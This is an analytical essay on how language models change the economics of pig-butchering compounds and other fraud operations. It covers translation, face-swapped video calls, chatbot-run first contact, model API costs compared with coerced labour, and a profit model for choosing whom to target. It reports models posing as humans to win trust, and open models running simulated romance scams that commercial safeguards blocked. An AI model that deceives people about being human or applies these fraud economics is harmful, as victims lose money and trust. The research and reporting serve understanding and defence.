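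Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the man trafficked to Myanmar who had four days to make each victim fall in love, is from southern India and speaks Malayalam. He used software built on American models to pose as a Singaporean woman named Ella. His targets included a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. Records he smuggled out to the Associated Press cover some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month, according to its report *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026).

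If he worked 16 hours a day without a day off, he approached a new person every 35 seconds on average. Almost all of them can have received little more than an opening message, so the 50,000 measures how many people he could approach and is weak evidence of how many relationships he could maintain. His other figure, more than 100 people in conversation during a typical shift, comes closer to measuring that. But workers in the compounds were already handling dozens of chats at once, and his account doesn't show how many he could have managed without the software.

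### Faces for the video calls

A victim may eventually want to see the person who has been writing. Brief video calls with face-swapping software, which replaces the caller's face on screen while he talks, were already routine among the 34 insiders. One insider belonged to an all-male team whose members posed as soldiers. Whenever a victim wanted a call, they used one laptop that gave them all the same face, so they could share a persona.

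Some companies have since made these calls a separate job. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* (2026) summarizes reporting by *WIRED* on recruitment advertisements for "AI models", people who appear on camera behind a generated face. The advertisements mention about 100 live calls a day. In a 12-hour shift, that is roughly seven minutes per call, including the time between calls. A presenter can therefore serve many conversation workers but can hardly know the victims. The presenter has to be charming for a few minutes and relies on the conversation worker for the history of the relationship.

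Good presenters seem to be scarce. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* mentions presenters, with real or generated faces, who ask as much as $6,000 a month. The compound in Bavet said it had paid $4,500, once, for a worker it could keep. The comparison is rough, because $6,000 is the top of an advertised range and a captive also costs money to guard and feed, but it suggests that face-swapping has changed who can do the job without eliminating it. Frank on Fraud's article also describes a service that rents out women for video calls by monthly subscription, without face-swapping. Its customers are fraudsters who work alone, so even a one-person operation can now hire someone for the work that text cannot do.

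### How much runs without people

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that the criminals it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. They included a scam network that appeared to be in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also describes accounts that probably belonged to networks in Myanmar and Nigeria, so the practice extended beyond the compounds.

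The most automated operation described in public since then is Date Bait, which OpenAI named and disclosed in February 2026. It very likely ran from Cambodia. The operators bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A man who followed the link met a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked him to choose from a menu of women and relationships, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT wrote some of the replies, and the rest were automated. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to make larger and larger payments.

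A program therefore handled first contact by itself and did part of the trust stage. Its task was easier than that of a conversation worker who texts a stranger and pretends to have the wrong number, because every man who reached it had already clicked on an advertisement, and much of the exchange was choosing from a list. OpenAI thinks the advertisements were a key reason people engaged. The operation also kept many staff, with departments for lead generation, reception and supervision, and a status report that listed who was responsible for each victim. OpenAI estimates that the operation defrauded hundreds of people a month, but bases this on what the scammers wrote.

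A later case looks less automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. They also used it to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals and accommodation. These advertisements suggest that the network still needed people to hold its conversations.

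Voice fraud has changed in a similar way. In May 2026, police in Johor, Malaysia, arrested 35 Chinese nationals who had used AI voice translation to offer fake jobs to people in Spain, according to OECD's *Malaysian Police Bust AI-Powered Scam Syndicate Targeting Spain* (2026). AI translation may therefore be starting to lower the language barrier that protects investment-fraud call centres from cheaper competitors, although one police case doesn't show how well the translation worked. Greek police described a crew that phoned people about a supposed fibre-optic installation and, if someone hesitated, called back in the cloned voice of a relative who confirmed the story. vimatisko.gr's *Κλωνοποιούσαν με ΑΙ τις φωνές συγγενών και άδειαζαν τα θύματά τους* (2026) reports at least six such frauds. The crew still used human callers, and "collectors" who went to victims' homes for cash and jewellery.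 Police arrested two of the collectors just after they had taken valuables worth €30,000.

Researchers have gone further than any documented criminal group. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can replace the human operators that fraudulent calls have needed. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own, run romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models were not capable enough, and safeguards stopped the leading commercial models. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could run the scams and did not refuse. The targets were also simulated, so the study is better evidence that agents can carry out the steps of a scam than that real people would fall for it.

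A criminal operation that ran this way would probably not show up in public evidence. It would have no trafficked workers who could later escape and talk to researchers, and if it used an open model on its own computers, OpenAI would never see its messages. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that no such operation exists. There is better evidence that such operations have not replaced the compounds, because trafficked conversation workers and advertisements for new ones continue to appear.

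### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could carry out the trust stage with real people. They recruited volunteers from the first author's university and its wider network, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a model, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They came from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

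The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. The model partner was a purpose-built system in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized earlier days so that the system could refer back to them. The system could also restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners had similar invented biographies and followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from scam manuals and victims' chats. They kept the conversations friendly but not romantic.

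At the end, participants rated how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. Average trust was higher for the model (*p* = 0.007), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 1,000 if participants trusted both equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004). The model also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could more easily be chance (*p* = 0.076). Reliability matters for fraud because someone about to send money has to believe that the other person is dependable as well as kind.

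On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46 percent installed the model's app and 18 percent installed the human's, or about ten and four of the 22 participants. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, McNemar's exact test for paired yes-or-no results gives *p* of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The apps and the pretexts for installing them also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which a group of graduates may have found more useful.

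Participants may have trusted the model more because they enjoyed talking to it more. They sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One called it "a very good listener" and another found the chats "almost addictive". This may be due more to attentive, patient replies than to any special skill at manipulation. But that kind of attention is scarce in a compound, where a worker with dozens of open chats can give each victim only a few moments.

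The experiment compared one carefully built system with university employees who happened to be available, so it is unclear how the model would compare with real scammers. Gressel and colleagues think experienced scammers would have done better than the employees, who had neither months of practice nor a captive's desperation. But a captive is also exhausted, frightened and busy with many victims, and could easily do worse than a rested university employee. The experiment can't settle which of these effects is larger.

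The study's setting also removed the points at which most frauds fail. Most real targets ignore a message from a stranger, but these participants had agreed to chat every day. They also knew a university was running the study, which gave them some reason to think a recommended app would be safe. Nobody asked them for money. The 46 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many people would pay a scammer, and seven days is too short to show whether the system would stay consistent for the months a real trust stage can last.

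After the 22 participants learned that one of their two partners had been a model, 20 correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the participants must have noticed real differences that they had explained away at the time. Some had become suspicious during the week but accepted the model's denials. People who expect to meet models in their private chats might be harder to fool.

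Both models are now generations old. Newer ones keep track of long conversations better, so the experiment probably understates how well a current model could play the part. Commercial models may refuse to play it, though. The ones in the experiment readily posed as human, while the leading models that Francis and colleagues tested in 2026 resisted running a romance scam. But the experiment asked for friendly conversation, which looks innocent, whereas the 2026 test asked for a scam run from start to finish.

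### Why people still close

Companies leave the extraction stage to senior closers partly because a mistake there is costly. Gressel and colleagues say in their main text that all their insiders reported this practice, but in the appendix they count only 127 of 145. They give two other reasons for it. The closer has to improvise, read the victim's emotions and answer objections at once, and the same senior staff run the fake investment site, invent the transactions it displays and arrange the laundering.

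These reasons for a company not to let a conversation worker close predate language models, and some apply to models more than others.

A lack of ability is the hardest to establish. Models already write some of the messages at this stage. The romance-baiting network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that urged victims to invest, and excuses for those who tried to withdraw their money. The mentor in Date Bait used it to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay. In each case a person decided what to ask for and when, so these cases show that model-written text is good enough to send, but not that a model could run the negotiation. Nobody has tested that with real victims.

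A company has at least as much reason to worry about costly mistakes from a model as from a junior worker. Suppose that a victim who is ready to invest will pay $20,000 if the extraction succeeds, as in the invented organization above. If a model succeeded five percentage points less often than a closer, the company would lose $1,000 per victim on average, so using the model would make sense only if the closer's time on that victim were worth more than $1,000. A clumsy message in the contact stage wastes only one phone number, and the company can buy 100,000 of them for €5. Companies can therefore experiment freely with greetings but have good reason to be careful with extraction, even if they think the model is nearly as good as a closer. Models will probably take over extraction first in frauds that take small sums from many people, or in companies where victims are waiting for a closer.

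A fraud company has good reason not to trust captive workers with the money. Another team took over the account once the relationship was stable, so one worker told Gressel and colleagues, "I do not know how they cheat the money." A model has no motive to steal or escape. But a vendor that runs the model may read the conversations and expose the company by passing them on, as OpenAI did with the Poipet network. Running an open model on the company's own computers avoids this.

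The risk of an expensive error best explains why models have not replaced closers. The evidence is indirect, because most of the insiders were low-level workers whom companies had deliberately kept out of the extraction stage. Even if a model did all the talking, someone would still have to do the closer's job of controlling the website and the accounts that receive the money.

### Which shortages the models relieve

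A fraud company can face five labour shortages, in workers, languages, skill, effort and safe places to work. The uses of language models documented so far affect some of these shortages much more than others.

| Use | Shortage it relieves | Extent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Translating text | Languages | Large, in everyday use |
| Translating speech | Languages | Early cases |
| Polishing tone, drafting replies, roleplay | Skill, and some effort | Large for conversation workers, partial for closers |
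| Automatic greetings and first replies | Workers | In use at the contact stage |
| One worker handling more victims | Workers | Pilots in 2024–25, with software on sale since |
| Monitoring staff and victims' moods | Effort | On sale, effect unknown |
| Face-swapped video calls | Skill, by letting one presenter serve many workers | In use, but creates demand for presenters |

Translation also makes workers easier to find, because a company that no longer needs English or Spanish speakers can take almost anyone who can type. This is consistent with the recruiters' shift to less qualified people, although they may have had other reasons. Koorimannil alone covered countries that would once have required speakers of half a dozen or more languages.

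By drafting messages, language models relieve a shortage of effort that guards cannot. Threats can make a captive worker send more messages but not warmer ones, because he has no wish to be charming. If a model writes the warm messages, he only has to copy and paste them. The companies still need someone to make him do that for 16 hours a day, and the debts and fines in the Poipet records suggest that they continue to use coercion.

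No documented use of language models makes it easier for fraud companies to find a safe place to work. A worker who uses ChatGPT still needs a desk and a bed, and the companies still seem to expect to house many workers. At least 25 new compounds went up in Myanmar after the crackdown on the Thai border in autumn 2025, according to satellite images that the Associated Press cited in June 2026.

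## Whether a model is cheaper than a coerced worker, and how much output that adds

The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed in 2024 and 2025 said that companies still relied on trafficked workers mainly because these workers cost less than paid access to a model. The researchers don't report how many of the 34 insiders said this or what costs they were comparing, and few captives would have seen what the companies paid. Published prices allow a rough check of the claim.

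### A month of conversation at two prices

Suppose a company runs 40 conversations that each need 60 replies a day, or 72,000 replies over 30 days. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for each token the model writes (output) than for each token it reads (input). If the model reads 4,000 tokens before each reply and writes 50, it uses 288 million input tokens and 3.6 million output tokens over the month. These token counts per reply are reasonable, since the system in the seven-day experiment wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and read a persona, summaries of earlier days and the latest messages.

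In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its strong model GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the same prices for a rival model. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, cost one eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50. Providers also offer caching, which stores text that repeats across requests and makes it far cheaper to read again.

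A worker's cost is harder to establish. The compound in Bavet said it had paid $4,500 for one man. That is $250 a month over an 18-month contract, or $750 a month if the worker escapes after six months. Most of the survivors in Amnesty's study received no pay, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a man lured to a compound in Laos received the $1,200 salary he had been promised, as did others he worked with. Rainforest Journalism Fund describes an offer of $1,035 a month from a casino in Laukkai, then a large scam hub in Myanmar, which suggests that $1,200 is not an outlier.

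The remaining costs are guesses. Food, a bed, a desk and a share of the cost of guards might come to between $150 and $400 a month. Some workers may also earn commission. A conversation worker in the invented organization above adds $10,000 a month, so a 5 percent commission would cost the company $500. The monthly total then ranges from $400 for an unpaid captive to $2,850 for a well-paid worker who soon leaves.

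| Who writes the 72,000 replies | Monthly cost | With 90 percent of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | $31 | $8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | $2,448 | $536 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | $918 | $305 |
| Coerced worker | $400 to $2,850 | |

At current prices, the cheap model costs less than a tenth as much as even an unpaid captive. The strong model costs six times as much as that captive without caching, and somewhat more than the captive with caching.

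The insiders' claim was therefore partly right when they made it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the messages in the experiment, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A company that paid its workers nothing would have lost money by switching to the model without caching, but would have saved about $95 a month per worker with 90 percent of the input cached. Claude Haiku 3, an older and weaker model on the same price list, would have done the month's writing for about $77 without caching. Companies may have found such models too clumsy. They may also have counted the cost of building a system around the model, since the researchers had to add separate parts for timing, memory and restarting quiet conversations before their system could pass for a person.

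### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The cost depends most on how much the model reads. If each exchange adds 100 tokens to a chat, the conversation grows by 6,000 tokens a day and reaches 180,000 by the end of the month. A model that rereads the whole chat before each reply would read an average of 90,000 tokens per reply instead of 4,000. Without caching, the month would cost about $650 with the cheap model and $52,000 with the strong one, so even the cheap model would cost more than an unpaid captive. Having the model read a summary instead avoids most of this expense, but the summary may leave out something the victim cares about.

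Many newer models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per reply would add $36 to the bill for the cheap model and $2,880 to the bill for the strong one. Small talk probably doesn't need that much reasoning, but answering a suspicious victim's questions might.

The comparison also overstates the worker's output, because 2,400 replies in a 16-hour day leaves only 24 seconds for each. A captive who sends one reply a minute does 40 percent of the work in the table, which a model would do for $12 or $979.

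On the other hand, a company can make money from a captive in ways that it cannot from a model. It can sell him to another compound, perhaps for what it paid, or ransom him to his family. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. If one family in ten paid a company that much, the ransoms would average $4,000 per worker and cover most of the purchase price. Some recruits also pay to be recruited. The young man who accepted the Laukkai offer gave a job agent $360.

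A company has already paid for the captives it holds, so replacing one with a model saves only his upkeep and pay, perhaps $150 a month. Not buying another captive also saves the $4,500 purchase price. A company that switches to models would therefore probably begin by buying fewer people and keep using the ones it has. Those workers can already use a free chatbot, which gives the company much of a model's fluency without paying for the replies.

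Finally, the calculation treats a model's conversation as equal to a worker's. If the model persuaded 4 percent fewer victims, the invented organization, where a worker adds $10,000 a month, would lose $400 a month per worker replaced, as much as an unpaid captive costs. With the cheap model, it could make up the loss by opening more conversations at $31 for every 40, as long as it could find more people worth talking to.

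### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Their paper for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one model answered questions from a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

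At that rate, the $2,448 bill for the strong model's conversation would drop below $400 in about eight and a half months and reach $188 after a year. But Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Models have been able to hold a friendly chat for years, so the price of that ability is probably falling at closer to the slower rate. None of the five benchmarks measures warmth or persuasion, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

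Estimates also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline from posted prices for 3,208 models. An individual model's price changes by only about 10 percent a year after release. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, and at that pace the strong model's bill would take about two and a half years to fall below $400. The buyer's cost per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, though, and excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the estimated annual decline by two-thirds.

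Epoch's measure is probably the better guide for fraud, because a company that wants passable small talk can buy the cheapest model that produces it, without paying for long reasoning. Such models can quickly get cheaper. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a July 2026 price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna that would have reduced the month's bill from $310 to $62. By late November, the same work would have cost $31 with Luna's successor.

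Further price cuts of this kind hardly matter to a fraud company. A model's fee of $31 a month is already far less than a worker's upkeep, and making it free would save the company only one more dollar a day. Cheaper strong models would matter more, if victims can tell them from weaker ones.

### Cheaper frauds and more frauds

A lower labour bill raises an organization's profit on each fraud but doesn't by itself increase the number of frauds. The invented organization completes 30 frauds a month with 60 conversation workers. Replacing 60 unpaid captives with the cheap model would save it about $22,000 a month, and one additional fraud brings in $20,000. Full automation would therefore be worth little more to its managers than one extra fraud a month, unless it also increased the number of frauds.

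How much automating conversations could increase the number of frauds depends on the staff who do the other work. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87 percent of the staff were conversation workers and 13 percent did everything else. If that 13 percent were already working at full capacity and nobody else could help them, automating every conversation would reduce costs without adding any frauds.

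At the other extreme, every freed worker could do the remaining work as well as the people who do it now. The whole staff would then do what 13 percent did before, and output could rise to about 7.7 times its old level (1/0.13). This calculation is an application of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

Between the extremes, let *q* be the amount of remaining work a freed worker gets through, as a fraction of what a present specialist does. Output then rises by a factor of

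*M* = (0.13 + 0.87*q*) / 0.13 ≈ 1 + 6.7*q*

If freed workers are a tenth as productive as the specialists, *M* is about 1.7. At a quarter, it is about 2.7.

The true value of *q* is probably low but above zero. Companies keep captives away from the money, and a worker recruited for his typing may not be good at persuading people to invest. But some workers are promoted. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that team leaders encouraged workers to aim for promotion to team leader or even supervisor, and that supervisors could come and go freely. Another described a company of around 100 people in teams of 12, which implies about eight team leaders. Without captives to watch, these leaders would have time for other work and might be better at it than the people they had supervised.

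The figure of 7.7 is less exact than it looks because it is based on the number of workers rather than how much work they can do. The 13 percent includes people whose work hardly grows with the number of frauds, since one fake investment site can serve 300 victims about as easily as 30. If only half of the 13 percent had to grow in step with output, the same calculation would give a maximum of about 14. Closers with idle hours could also handle more frauds before anyone changed jobs, and models might speed up some of the closers' work.

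A headcount also leaves out limits set by people who aren't on the company's staff, such as money mules and the outside launderers it hires. In the invented organization, receiving accounts cap the number of frauds at 35 a month, whatever *q* is. The range from 1 to 7.7 is therefore useful mainly for showing why the 87 percent shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Compounds or small crews

A compound that pays its workers nothing saves about $370 a month for each one it replaces with the cheap model, before counting any ransom it gives up. Groups that rely on willing workers can save much more. A Nigerian crew member who keeps 30 to 40 percent of his takings would earn $3,000 to $4,000 a month if he brought in the same $10,000 as the hypothetical conversation worker. His chairman could instead run 1,000 conversations on the cheap model for about $765 a month. This comparison overstates the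 savings, because the crew member usually also persuades his victims to pay.

Call centres also pay wages, but their work requires speech. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for a live voice model, or $528 for 22 eight-hour working days, plus a separate charge for the text model behind it. That may well be less than a fluent German speaker's salary, though the centre would still need someone to press the victim for larger sums.

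Models also give small crews a new ability, whereas they only make an existing one cheaper for compounds. Members of Nigerian crews already carry on long romances by text, so a small group can sustain weeks of conversation with a few victims. But it could not sustain hundreds of these conversations at once in languages its members don't speak. Compounds did this by buying people, which was not an option for a crew in an apartment.

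The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* makes the most direct case that labour limited organized fraud. It says a trained worker had to hold each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a network could approach at once, and that AI removed this limit. Its only evidence that labour was the limit is indirect. Operations linked to AI vendors take in more, but this may be because larger operations buy more software. The claim has better support elsewhere. Companies went to the trouble of trafficking people across borders and guarding them, mostly to have them write messages, and adopted language models for that work as soon as they could.

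A second argument for the ceiling concerns frauds that criminals never attempted. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, describes a fake employer that puts a programmer through several rounds of interviews to steal his email login. Goregaokar says criminals could always have done this without a model, but building the company's website, staging the interviews and reading the stolen email cost too much for an ordinary target. Patrick McKenzie, the host, thinks such groups are "no longer blocked on the amount of cognition available". If they are right, the old headcounts understate the role of labour, because they leave out every fraud that was too laborious to try. Goregaokar also says that a version of the scheme hit at least five programmers who use the language Rust within days of his writing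 about it. That shows that someone is attempting the scheme, but not that a model made it affordable.

But McKenzie also argues that banks don't have to catch every criminal transfer. By making transfers harder, they push the thief toward gift cards and cryptocurrency, or force him to expose himself or an accomplice. A cheap model doesn't give a new crew a closer or a bank account in someone else's name.

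The crew may be able to buy what it lacks, since launderers advertise on guarantee marketplaces and even fraudsters who work alone can rent presenters for video calls. If a fraud brings in $20,000, a newcomer can pay a launderer and a hired closer several thousand dollars each and still make money. Nobody has counted how many crews have started this way.

If many crews entered, they would compete for the same scarce launderers and closers and bid up their fees. Much of the money the crews saved on conversation would then go to those launderers and closers. Total fraud would grow only if the higher fees drew in more launderers, mules and closers, or if the existing ones could handle more work.

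## Finding victims worth pursuing

A crew that can run 1,000 conversations for about $765 a month still has to find 1,000 people who will answer, and few of them will have money and be willing to send it. Contact details are cheap, at €5 for 100,000 German phone numbers. Separating the few people worth pursuing from everyone else is expensive, and organizations either have workers do it or pay marketers to do it.

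### Where prospects come from

Mass messages are the cheapest way to find victims. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams based on Reddit data, separates click-based messages, which send the recipient straight to a malicious link, from reply-based ones, which are meant to start a conversation. A click adds little to the sender's costs, but a reply takes up a worker's time even if the recipient never pays.

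Many senders seem to keep no record of whom they have written to. Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, studied fake job offers by answering messages that other people had received and reported. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they tried to contact 7,028 numbers, using a language model to write replies. The 1,901 scammers who responded carried on as if they had written first, though they had never messaged the researchers' numbers. They also reused their texts heavily, and one template appeared 600 times with different recruiter and company names. Phone networks filter such messages, but *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examines 1.35 million user reports of texts that got through and describes how scammers keep changing their sender names, wording and links.

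On social media, scammers can look at a person's profile before they write. For *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues created 37 fictional personas on Truth Social and Bluesky and had language models write their replies. The personas liked and reposted popular content but never contacted anyone first. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, or between two and three new ones per persona per day. The researchers chose these platforms because they had seen many scammers there, so most people elsewhere probably attract fewer.

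Organizations also buy the details of people who have already lost money. Qurium, a digital forensics nonprofit that analysed the Scam Empire leak for the reporters, says in *THE MILKING* that the Georgian call-centre network received data on people other centres had defrauded. The network's "recovery" team then posed as lawyers or officials who could get the lost money back for a fee.

### What an interested person costs

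Investment-fraud call centres need people who already want to invest, and they get them mainly from affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission for each customer they deliver. Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes this process in the network that operated from Israel and several European countries. An affiliate places an advertisement on social media, often using a celebrity's name. People who follow the link leave their phone number on a page about a trading scheme. A call-centre employee rings them and talks them through a first deposit of about $250. The network pays the affiliate only after they make that deposit.

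About 7 percent of people who registered made that deposit. The network paid roughly $1,000 for each depositor, so each registration cost it about $70, over a million times the price of a bare phone number. Rates were higher for some countries. Qurium (2025) found payments of $1,250 for a victim in Spain and $1,350 for one in Canada. Over 12 months the network paid its affiliates at least $11 million, which was at least 10 percent of what it stole.

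The network could pay four times the first deposit because it expected at least $14,000 from the average victim. It may have actually taken less. Online News Association's *Scam Empire* puts the total for both leaked networks at no less than $275 million from about 32,000 people since 2021, or about $8,600 each. For the Georgian network alone, commonspace.eu reports $35 million from around 6,000 people, or about $5,800 each. A $1,000 commission would be 7 percent of $14,000 and 12 percent of $8,600.

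This arrangement puts much of the risk on the affiliates. They pay for advertisements that nobody clicks, and they earn nothing from the 13 in 14 registrants who never deposit. The network loses only the time its employees spend on the phone. Hundreds of affiliates worked for it, but 20 to 25 did most of the promotion. One affiliate made more than €800,000, according to internal expense reports that Financial Mirror describes.

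### Advertising on large platforms

Buying the advertisements is fairly easy. Horwitz (2025), a reporter for Reuters, ran test ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked whether people wanted a return of 10 percent a week. He told his advertising resellers that he didn't intend to follow the platforms' rules, and they charged him a slightly higher commission. The ads had a planned budget of about $300, reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries.

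That is about $8 per inquiry. If 7 percent of the people who inquired later deposited money, the advertising would cost roughly $120 per victim, far below the $1,000 that affiliates charged. The comparison is loose because Horwitz ran only one small test, and sending a question to a website is a weaker sign of interest than registering. But the gap suggests that affiliates charge for much more than advertising space. They probably have to replace banned accounts, and the few large affiliates may be able to demand high margins.

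Meta, which owns both platforms, has estimated how much of this advertising it carries. Reuters obtained internal documents containing the estimates, and Gulf Times reprinted its report as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. That works out to around $1.30 per thousand ads shown. Meta called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

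According to the documents, Meta also banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. This made finding victims more expensive for those advertisers but set no limit on it. The documents also describe how Meta's personalization system tends to show more scam ads to people who have clicked on one, which does some of the sorting that scammers would otherwise have to do, at no extra charge.

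Stricter checks on advertisers can reduce scam ads in one country, but partly by moving them to others. Taiwan made Meta verify the identity of all advertisers, and its government says investment-scam ads then fell by 96 percent. Taiwan had also introduced other measures, and Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification found a smaller immediate fall, of up to 29 percent. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), another reprint of Reuters reporting, adds that Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. Elsewhere, a banned advertiser could open a new account.

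In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by doing too little to stop scam ads. The Commission had found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year.

Language models probably add little to this step. When Horwitz placed his ads, Meta's software offered him ten variants with new text and AI-generated people, with an option to test them all and spend his money on the most successful. Any advertiser can get this help without a separate model. Getting the ads past the platform's checks and keeping an account open are harder.

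### Herley's model of whom to pursue

Once people respond to a scam, the organization running it has to decide how many to pursue. Cormac Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Microsoft Research, 2012) treats this as a problem of sorting people under uncertainty.

Some people are viable, meaning that they will yield money if the scammer pursues them. Their share of the population is the victim density, *d*. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain of *G*, and pursuing anyone else costs *C*. The scammer pursues a fraction *tp* of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a fraction *fp* of the others (the false positive rate). The expected return per person in the population is then

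*R* = *d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*

Pursuing everyone means setting both rates to 1, which is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in 100 is viable, a success must bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

A scammer can do better by looking for signs of viability, such as age, income or an eager reply. Suppose he combines these signs into a score and pursues everyone above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more viable people but also more of the others, and each further reduction adds a worse mix. He should stop when the gain from the extra viable people just equals the cost of the extra failures, which happens when

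d*tp*/d*fp* = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) · (*C*/*G*)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots *tp* against *fp*. If the density is 1 percent and the gain is nine times the cost of a failure, the right side is 11. The scammer should keep lowering the threshold only while each additional percentage point of non-viable people brings in at least 11 percentage points of the viable ones.

An implausible opening email can be profitable because it deters people who would reply but later back out. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but talking to the people who reply takes work. Suppose a believable email draws 1,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will eventually pay, while an absurd one draws 40 replies, 8 of them from people who will pay. If each person who pays is worth $900 and each one who doesn't costs $100, the believable email loses $80,000 and the absurd one earns $4,000.

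Herley used this reasoning to explain why 51 percent of the scam emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent named a different West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers may have copied the first successful scammers, many of whom were Nigerian, and a scammer in Lagos can supply Nigerian documents and accomplices more easily than Romanian ones. These objections weaken Herley's explanation of why scammers wrote such emails, but they don't affect the calculation of when a strict filter is profitable.

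The calculation also implies that scammers should use more believable openings when conversation costs less. If a failure costs $10 instead of $100, the believable email earns $8,200 and the absurd one about $6,900. Romance-baiting is at least consistent with this, since its wrong-number messages put off few people and the company does most of its filtering in the first few exchanges. Call centres also filter in conversation. Employees in the Scam Empire leak asked about age, occupation and salary, and one quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because someone that young was unlikely to have much money.

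### What cheaper failures do to the number of victims

Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and viable people score 1.81 higher on average. Given one viable and one non-viable person, the scammer then scores the viable one higher 90 percent of the time. With *d* at 1 percent and *G*/*C* at 9, the most profitable threshold selects about 34 percent of viable people and 1.3 percent of the rest. The first row of the table shows the result for a population of 100,000, of whom 1,000 are viable. Each other row recalculates the best threshold after a change.

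| Change from the starting case | People pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 338 |
| Failures cost half as much | 3,700 | 486 |
| Failures cost a tenth as much | 17,500 | 803 |
| Failures cost a tenth as much, density halves | 9,200 | 340 |
| Density doubles | 4,200 | 977 |
| Sorting improves from 90 to 95 percent | 2,000 | 553 |

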